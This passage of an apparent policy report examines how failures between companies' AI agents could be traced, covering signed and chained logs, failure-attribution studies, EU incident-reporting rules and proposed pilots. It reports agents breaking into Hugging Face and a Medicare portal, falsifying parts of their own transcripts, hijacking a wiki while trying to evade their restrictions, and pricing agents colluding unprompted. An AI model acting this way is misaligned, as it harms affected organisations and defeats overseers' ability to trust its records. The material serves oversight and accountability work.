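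Attackers can steal identifiers, and an issuer may not do its job. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that the certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An auditor could test an issuer by picking 100 of its agent identifiers and asking it to name a real, reachable company for each.

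Agent identity standards are unfinished. NIST's identity project has published principles but not yet a practice guide, and Reid and colleagues list these standards among the missing pieces that controls depend on. An identifier is useful only if other companies recognise it, so the first companies to adopt one gain little.

### What a signature proves

To sign a record, a company's software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. The company publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed.

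As with agent cards, a valid signature doesn't make the content true, so a seller that signs "the goods left on 13 May" may be mistaken or lying. The signature also doesn't show that the seller recorded everything or that its agent had permission to act, and if someone stole the key, the seller may not have signed at all.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log that makes later changes easier to detect. The organisation that receives a request records which agent made it, which model acted, the time, the tool called and a hash of the tool's inputs. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so editing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain. But the chain stays intact if the organisation never writes an entry in the first place. Unless an outsider holds an earlier hash, the organisation could also drop the latest entries, or rebuild and re-sign the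 log, undetected.

The other party to the deal can be that outsider. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts signed by the receiving side. If the seller returns a signed receipt for the manufacturer's order, it can't later claim that the order gave a different date. The manufacturer could not prove the date from its own log, because it could have falsified the entry.

Two companies could still agree to falsify their records. An independent register makes this harder, because a company that registers a record's hash cannot later replace the record. *AIREP* (2026) cites RFC 9943, a published internet specification for such registers. Under it, a service registers a company's signed statement and returns a receipt. The specification covers statements from a single issuer, so companies would need a further rule to connect the manufacturer's statements with the seller's.

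### Proposals for a common log

According to *AI Identity* (2026), when one company's agent delegates to another's, both companies must produce consistent records that refer to each other. Formats for such records are emerging, but none has been widely adopted. Srinivasan points to the OpenTelemetry project, which has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decisions. Companies that followed the same conventions could combine their logs without translating them.

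Srinivasan wants the law to require a record at every handoff of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. This is a good minimum, but it would not be enough to trace the late delivery. It omits the deployers, here the manufacturer and the seller, as well as the shared reference number and the definitions each side applied.

The reference number is easy to lose. A2A gives each task an identifier that both agents can see, but the seller's booking with the delivery company would be a separate task with a different identifier. Unless the seller's agent copies the manufacturer's number into the booking, the delivery company can't tell which purchase the booking belongs to.

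### Tracing the late delivery

Suppose the manufacturer, the seller and the delivery company all recorded the purchase under the number 7731. Their joined log might look like this (the times are invented for the example).

| Time | Whose log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:12 | Manufacturer | Purchasing agent orders 500 units with the deadline 14 May. Definition in use: arrival date |
| 4 May, 09:12 | Seller | Sales agent receives the order, with the same hash. Definition in use: dispatch date |
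| 4 May, 09:13 | Seller | Sales agent accepts the order and books a three-day service, with collection on 14 May |
| 4 May, 09:13 | Delivery company | Delivery agent confirms to the sales agent that the goods will arrive on 17 May |
| 14 May, 16:40 | Delivery company | Driver collects 500 units |
| 17 May, 10:05 | Delivery company | Driver delivers 500 units |

The matching hashes show that nobody altered the order on its way to the seller. The driver kept to the agreed dates. The second row shows the misunderstanding. The fourth shows that the sales agent received the true arrival date 13 days in advance, so it could have told the manufacturer.

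The investigator can see the misunderstanding only because both companies logged their definitions, which come from each company's settings and do not appear in the messages.

### When one company's log is missing

Without the seller's log, the manufacturer still has its order and the seller's signed receipt, and the delivery company still has the booking. If the booking includes the number 7731, an investigator can see that the seller arranged collection for the day the manufacturer needed the goods.

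The investigator can't see why. The seller's system may have defined "deadline" as the dispatch date, the sales agent may have misread the order, or the parts may not have been ready any earlier. A shared definition could solve the first problem and a better agent could solve the second, but neither would help if the parts weren't ready.

Failures are harder to trace through longer chains. Suppose a warehouse company packs the goods, so four organisations handle the order in turn. If each holds a usable record 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. To raise this to 95%, each organisation would need a usable record almost 99% of the time.

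If both sides of every handoff store the message, it is lost only when both organisations lose their records. This raises the chance that the records of all three handoffs survive to about 97%. Internal records, such as the seller's definition of "deadline", are not protected this way because nobody else has a copy. The agents could solve this by sending their definitions with the order, which might also have prevented the late delivery.

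The assumption that the organisations lose their logs independently is doubtful. If all four store their logs with the same cloud company, they may lose them together, and the chance of a complete set would be closer to 90%. More worryingly, the organisation at fault may have the strongest reason to lose its log. A rule could therefore presume that a missing log would have counted against the organisation that should have kept it, unless that organisation can explain the loss.

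### From what happened to what caused it

Even a complete log shows only what happened. To show that a step caused the failure, an investigator must show that changing that step would have changed the outcome. Either a clearer order or a question from the sales agent would have prevented the late delivery.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, and chooses the earliest if there are several. For the late delivery, this would probably be the purchasing agent's ambiguous order. The rule works well enough for an engineer repairing one company's system. Between companies, it would tend to place the blame on buyers simply because their agents usually send the first message.

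In the hospital shortage, no single hospital could have prevented the harm by ordering less. In such cases, *DCFA* (2026) selects the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. That error might be the largest hospital's order, even if its agent followed the same policy as all the others.

Another option is to divide the responsibility. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of each correction over every possible sequence of corrections. In the late delivery, the clearer order and the question would each get half. But this measures influence on the outcome, not fault. Whether the seller should have asked depends on the contract and on what is normal in the trade.

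### How well software finds the cause

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model can find decisive errors. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer difficult questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and the other was built by hand and had five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed these cases until they agreed.

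GPT-4o then looked for the same errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The percentages below are averages over both types of system and over runs with and without access to the correct answer.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
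| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% figures come from different methods, though Nugteren quotes them as if one system had achieved both. The best result for identifying the step was barely better than guessing. The hand-built system's logs ran to as many as 130 steps, and in the longest ones all three methods almost never found the right step.

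Nugteren argues that if attribution is this hard with full logs, providers can't diagnose multi-agent failures alone. Her conclusion is probably right, but these figures are weak support for it because they come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models are much more capable. A better reason is that the experiment gave the model every agent's messages, while a provider investigating the late delivery would have only its own side of the exchange.

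Zhang and colleagues also found that every method correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in the hand-built system. A marketplace operator could use such a method to find a product that often causes failures, even if the method were unreliable for any single order.

Research in 2026 has changed both the methods and how their answers are scored, so newer results are not always comparable with these. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several defensible explanations. A model performed well when researchers ran it several times and compared its ranking of likely causes with several perspectives. Such a ranking can help an investigator decide where to look first. It is less useful for deciding which of two companies should pay, because both companies' preferred explanations may be near the top.

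Newer methods also differ in how they check their answers. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model judges from the log whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* re-runs the step and measures how the outcomes change. Re-running the step gives stronger evidence but requires the agent as well as the log. The seller's provider would have to keep the agent version that handled the order, and the model provider might already have retired the model it ran on. A rule on preserving evidence after serious incidents should therefore cover agent versions too.

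### The attack on Hugging Face

In the clearest real case of an attack being traced from one AI company to another, the attacker was at first unknown. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company had reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model the agents used, and its logs did not show who was responsible.

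OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but at first nothing connected this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It also said that its investigators had come across the same third-party account and the name of an OpenAI server.

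A week after the attack ended, the two companies connected their investigations by comparing a few details that both had recorded. They had no shared reference number, and an agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to present a valid identifier. The case is good evidence for keeping detailed logs on both sides, but weaker evidence that companies will manage to match those logs in a commercial dispute, where one side may not want the connection found. OpenAI might also have taken longer to recognise the credentials' importance if Hugging Face had kept the attack secret.

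Later investigations show that much work remains even when the responsible company is known. A report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 17,600 recovered actions. The investigators matched Hugging Face's platform logs with logs from an outside computing environment that the agents had used, and neither set alone would have given them the same picture.

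*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had supplied a more complete set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps in an earlier one, but METR says the data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

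METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although every case was small in scale. If a company signs a transcript that its agent has falsified, the signature will still be valid. Software outside the agent's control should therefore make the record, and investigators should compare it with the counterparty's log wherever they can.

### What to keep, and for how long

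Storing ordinary messages costs little. A million orders with 20 messages each, at 5 kilobytes per message, take up about 100 gigabytes, which would cost $2 a month at an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte. Connecting many companies' systems is much more expensive, as the US audit trail for share trading showed. Reading the records is also much more expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

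Confidentiality is a harder problem. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* contains a hash of each tool's inputs instead of the inputs, so a reader can't see the price or the goods. But a hash is useful to an investigator only if one of the companies still has the original message to compare with it. A simple hash can also reveal short entries. Someone who wants to know a delivery date can hash all 365 dates in a year and see which one matches. Companies can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping that number secret.

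The people who analyse the logs can also leak what is in them. Hugging Face ran its analysis on its own computers with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It did so mainly because commercial models had refused the task, but this also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR worked partly on OpenAI's premises and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Similar terms could make companies more willing to let an investigator in, but readers then have to trust the investigator's account of what is missing.

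Keeping messages for a long time is riskier when they contain personal data. In the recruitment case, the messages may reveal that an applicant took parental leave. Chan and colleagues warn that if logs tied to agent identifiers leak, attackers can pick out valuable targets and learn which services those targets use. They also warn that less anonymity can deter whistleblowers.

But deleting records early can protect the employer more than the applicants. If the employer keeps its log for six months and the provider of the applicant's agent keeps its log for 30 days, nobody can match the two logs after the first month. A pattern of unfair rejections might take a year to notice. Nugteren wants logs to be more detailed and kept longer in proportion to the risk. One way to do this is to delete ordinary parts orders after six months, but keep encrypted recruitment records for as long as an applicant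 can bring a claim. Neither company could decrypt them without an independent party's consent.

An auditor could test all this with a drill. The auditor picks 50 completed orders at random, gives every company two working days to produce its records, and tries to join the records into a complete chain for each order. The companies pass if at least 48 orders have a complete chain. Companies that can produce a complete chain for 99% of their orders have about a 99% chance of passing, while companies that can do so for 90% have about an 11% chance. These numbers are illustrative. The drill would reveal problems that a written logging policy would not, such as clocks that disagree or reference numbers that the seller never passed on.

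### A trial of joined logs

A successful drill would show that companies can join their records, but not that the joined records help anyone find the cause of a failure. Researchers could test whether they do by using failures whose causes are already known. Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures described in *ReCast* (2026), could serve as a template. Its developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that failed as a result, so they knew which agent and which step caused each failure.

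In a trial across companies, at least three providers would run simulated purchases with their own agents. Researchers would insert errors such as a wrong quantity or an expired spending limit. They would also need failures that no single agent caused, such as two agents using different definitions of "deadline", because if one agent were at fault in every case, the trial would reward investigators for always blaming one.

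The researchers would then assign each failure at random to investigators who get one company's log, separate logs from every company, or a joined log with shared reference numbers. If investigators found the right cause in 50% of cases with separate logs and 65% with joined ones, the researchers would need about 170 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also count how often investigators blamed an innocent company and how long each case took. They could withhold one company's log in another set of failures to see how much the answers got worse.

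If joined logs led to more correct answers without more false accusations, regulators would have good reason to require a common format and reference number. If separate logs worked just as well, each company could keep its own format and hand over its records after an incident. If one company's log were enough, most of the cost and privacy risk of joining records could be avoided.

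## Whether competing providers will share information, and who can require it

Investigators can combine logs only if every company hands over its part. After a failed deal, each company has reason to withhold its records, which might help the other side sue or reveal something useful to a competitor. EU law requires some disclosure, but mostly to an authority and rarely to the other companies.

### Why each report covers one side

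In the recruitment case, the screening agent's provider would report to a national authority, while the provider of the applicant's agent might not have to report. If the model behind the screening agent also tended to treat silence as a bad sign, the model's provider might have to report separately to the AI Office. If the employer recruits in five countries, five national authorities could each receive part of the account.

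Nugteren describes a vertical split between the AI Office and national authorities, and a horizontal split between providers, who each report only what their own logs show. She concludes that no single authority receives a complete picture. This slightly overstates the vertical split, because national authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. Its staff could compare the two reports. But the reports don't have to share a reference number, and the staff would still have nothing from the provider of the applicant's agent.

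The deadlines don't encourage companies to talk to each other either, because a provider could meet all of them without contacting the other company involved in an incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of systemic-risk models have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

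Commercial incentives make voluntary sharing unlikely. Suppose ten providers each know of a different failure. Publishing one costs its provider €200,000 in lost sales and saves each of the other nine €50,000. If all ten publish, each loses €200,000 and gains €450,000. But each would do better by staying silent while the others publish, so all ten may stay silent. They could form a group that shares only with members who also share, but neither the other members nor an authority that relies on providers' own reports can tell what a silent provider has seen.

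### The critique of the draft incident guidelines

The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 reports in September 2025, partly to help authorities identify harmful patterns early. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the guidance would miss patterns that arise between systems. They object that it assumes one system causes each incident and looks for a single event, when harm may build up through many small ones. Like Nugteren, they also object that outsiders have no structured way to report what they see.

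The objection about single systems is fair, but the Act is broader than the draft. Its definition of a serious incident, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. A provider therefore can't decline to report an incident merely because another company's agent also contributed. The guidance could make this explicit, as Fernández Ashman and her co-authors recommend.

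Better guidance alone would not address some of their examples. They cite the German petrol stations, but higher prices are not among the harms that make an incident "serious" under the Act, and a petrol station's pricing algorithm isn't a high-risk system. They also cite a cyberattack in which the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude. The attack shows how harm can accumulate, but it involved one company's model, so Anthropic could see the tasks together. They also describe the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026, although only the Article is binding.

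Later texts do not appear to address the critique. In August 2026, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft. The Commission issued a separate template for systemic-risk models in November 2025, but improving one provider's form does not add the other provider's records. Article 73 nominally took effect in August 2026, but the high-risk rules were postponed, so the Commission has time to revise the guidance before many providers need it.

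BSA (2025), a software trade association, wants narrower reporting and urged the Commission to focus on "genuinely serious harms". This would spare authorities many trivial reports, but a failure between agents may look trivial to each company that sees only part of it. A compromise would require full reports for serious harms and short, standardised entries for near misses, which authorities could search for patterns. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code of Practice already uses near misses in three of its measures, but the Act never mentions them.

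### What outside researchers found

The best evidence for outside reporting comes from two cases that became public in September 2026. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, they stored results there and left links and tips for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

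The researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, as Reuters had already reported.

A week later, other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

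Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki hijacking. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relies on Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier's statement that a report had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki hijacking. Regnier's published words don't specify which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the Hugging Face attack. This confusion is a reason for a public register that shows at least the date and subject of each report.

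Hennis doubts that the wiki case met the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. He adds that under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a provider to report a doubtful case.

Both cases involved one provider's agents, and both left traces on public websites. Outsiders would find it much harder to spot a failure between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that exchange private messages. They might still notice its effects, such as several hospitals running out of the same antibiotic.

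Article 85 of the Act already lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected infringement. This doesn't fully replace the reporting route that Fernández Ashman and her co-authors want, because agents can cause harm together without any company breaking the Act.

### The cost of late notice

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It took OpenAI at least 44 days to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

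A deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the delay after discovery. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have been late unless it made the discovery on or after 26 August. The delay before discovery depends on how well a company monitors its agents and on whether the other side can recognise the activity in its own logs.

Until an affected organisation discovers the incident or is told about it, it has no reason to change passwords, check what the agents saw or save the relevant logs. An organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost its entries for 18 June on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI gave notice.

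A simple remedy for problems in deals between agents would be a preservation notice. Within 24 hours of suspecting a problem, a company would tell the other side which interaction was involved and ask it to stop deleting records. The company wouldn't have to accept any blame or explain the cause, which it may not know.

### How a joint investigation could work

Nugteren recommends that the Commission and the AI Office write guidance on joint investigations, and that the AI Office, with help from member states, set up a channel for outside reports. She leaves the details to pilot projects. The table adds versions of these recommendations that an auditor could check, with illustrative numbers.

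| Remedy | Who would act | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for opening a joint investigation | Commission and AI Office | The AI Office opens an investigation within 10 working days if agents from at least two providers took part, the harm or near miss passes a published threshold, and no company can explain it from its own records |
| Minimum information to exchange | Commission and AI Office write the list, and companies supply the information | Within 5 working days, each company gives the investigator its messages, agent versions, settings and definitions of business terms |
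| Response plans agreed in advance | Companies through contracts, or marketplace operators through their terms | Each plan names a contact, sets a 24-hour deadline for preservation notices, states who may pause which agent, and requires a drill every year |
| Reports from users and researchers | AI Office, with national authorities | The authority replies within 5 working days and decides within 30 whether to investigate, with written reasons |

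These criteria would exclude the late delivery, which the manufacturer and the seller can settle as a contract dispute. They would include the hospital shortage, because patients could suffer serious harm and no hospital could explain the shortage from its own orders. But the ordering agents are not high-risk, so guidance alone couldn't force their providers to take part.

The information also has to be comparable. *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board by AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certification scheme, proposes a common way to classify incidents and near misses. Firms would record the source and type of failure, its consequences, how and when someone detected it, which control limited the loss, and what the firm changed afterwards. For multi-agent risk, they would also need to record the outside agents involved and a reference number that all the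 companies share. Without these, an authority could receive entries from twelve hospitals and not realise that they describe the same shortage.

Planning ahead matters because companies may not know whom to contact. After the July attack, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, before it had linked the attack to its own agents. A plan wouldn't have revealed that link, but it could have put the two security teams in touch earlier. The Future Society (2026) reports that the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, included closed sessions on the institutions needed to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents.

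Companies with conflicting interests can work on the same evidence, as they do in air accident investigations. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. The investigators aim to prevent further accidents and leave blame to the courts. Regulators also require airliners to carry flight recorders, an advantage that AI agents lack.

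The AI Office could build on Article 74 of the Act, which already lets national authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations, with the Office's support, of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. Article 74 covers cooperation between authorities, so the Commission would still need to explain what two competing providers must give the investigators.

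### What rivals have shared voluntarily

Competing providers have let each other test their models and find faults in them. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in June and July 2025, in simulated environments with some safeguards switched off, according to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. But the companies tested each model on its own, so the exercise provides no evidence about how their agents behave with each other.

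The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement to share information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It might cover a flaw that let attackers take over purchasing agents, but it would not cover a difference in how two agents interpret "deadline". The Institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether they have exchanged anything important.

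In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see much more than a researcher who studies published documents, but the pledges as reported don't include tests between the two companies' agents. If both companies admitted the same evaluator and let it combine what it learned at each, it could run such tests or compare the companies' logs.

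None of the three arrangements covers ordinary failures between commercial agents. All three involve model developers, but the companies that hold the records of a failed purchase include system providers and deployers. Reid and colleagues conclude that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close some coordination gaps.

### Who can require disclosure

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documents and other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers.

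The AI Office could therefore question two model providers about the same incident and compare their answers. Confidentiality rules limit what it could share between them, so its own staff would have to do much of the comparison. Its powers over model providers don't give it access to the logs of a manufacturer or hospital that only uses an agent.

Even a model provider's duty to report has gaps. TNW notes that the duty applies once a model is on the market, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch still consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

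US state laws are narrower. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack met this test. They object that a report is meant to start an investigation, yet a company may need to investigate first to establish whether its model was deceptive. A required report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

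Sector regulators can often demand more, but only from the companies they supervise. EU banks have had to report major technology incidents to financial supervisors since January 2025, and European supervisors can also demand information from technology suppliers they designate as critical. But a bank's agent may deal with a small retailer's agent, and the financial supervisor would normally have no authority over the retailer.

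The following table applies these powers to the hospital shortage.

| Who might act | Whose information they could require | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Providers of the models behind the agents | The hospitals' orders and the distributor's prices |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, once those rules apply | A legal basis, because the ordering agents are not high-risk |
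| Health authorities | Hospitals and perhaps the distributor, depending on national law | Details of the agents and their models |
| Competition authorities | Any company with relevant evidence | A reason to investigate, unless they suspect that companies restricted competition |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would add little. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check whether a signatory followed its own incident procedure. But the accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, so nobody could use it to make a company hand over its logs. It also doesn't bind the thousands of companies that deploy agents.

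Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities in countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. This would matter if a European buyer's agent and an American seller's agent failed together, since neither side's authorities could easily obtain all the records.

### What competition law restrains and what it polices

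Rivals have a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share, because EU and UK competition law forbids companies to coordinate in ways that restrict competition. Sharing plans for future prices can be enough to break that law. The log of the late delivery would raise little concern, because it mainly contains past dates and definitions. A joint test of pricing agents is riskier, because a seller that learned its competitor's agent matches every price rise within an hour could raise prices with less fear of losing customers.

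An independent laboratory could reduce the risk by running the test and telling each provider only its own result. Authorities can also say in advance what they will accept, as the US antitrust agencies did in 2014 when they stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement about AI incidents would help honest companies and remove an excuse for reluctant ones. It shouldn't automatically cover agreements on how fast to release new models, because delaying products can itself restrict competition. Amodei's proposal for industry coordination might involve such agreements.

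Competition authorities also have to watch for collusion between the agents themselves. On 31 March 2026, the UK's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq highlights the paper's warning that pricing agents can collude without being instructed to. The paper also describes a retail assistant that could concern all four regulators at once. But the regulators say the paper does not indicate their policy, and the law firm criticises them for proposing little beyond more research and discussion. The paper therefore creates no duty to test pricing agents together or report the results.

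Existing law may not cover everything the regulators worry about. If two sellers use their agents to carry out an agreement on prices, they break competition law just as they would if employees did it. But a company is generally allowed to observe a competitor's prices and respond independently. Agents that learn to follow each other's prices without any contact could therefore keep prices high even though no company has broken the law.

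An authority can at least obtain the evidence by requiring routine reports, as Germany does with petrol prices. Since 2013, petrol stations there have had to report price changes within minutes to a unit of the national competition authority, which doesn't need to suspect a particular station before collecting its prices. The reports have also given researchers data for studying pricing algorithms. However, the unit passes the prices on to consumer apps, where competing stations can read them. A similar scheme for AI agents could send bargaining records only to the authority, to keep competitors from seeing them.

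### What a pilot investigation would have to show

A pilot would have to show that companies produce their records even when those records implicate them. At least three providers and some of their customers could agree to receive unannounced requests for records over a year. The organisers would stage failures with known causes in simulated purchases. The records would implicate the company that received the request in half of the cases and clear it in the other half.

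Suppose companies produced complete records on time in 95% of the cases that cleared them, but in only 70% of those that implicated them. The organisers would need about 36 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Finding it would be a strong argument for a power to compel disclosure. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because companies that volunteer are probably more cooperative than others, and a staged failure can't lead to a lawsuit. The pilot should therefore include some real near misses.

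It would also have to show that joint investigation works better than the present system. The organisers could use the same measures as in the trial of joined logs, but compare a team that has the exchanged records with one that has only the separate reports providers would normally file. An independent reviewer would check whether any prices or bargaining strategies had reached a competitor. Three months later, the organisers could stage the same failures again to see whether the providers had fixed them.
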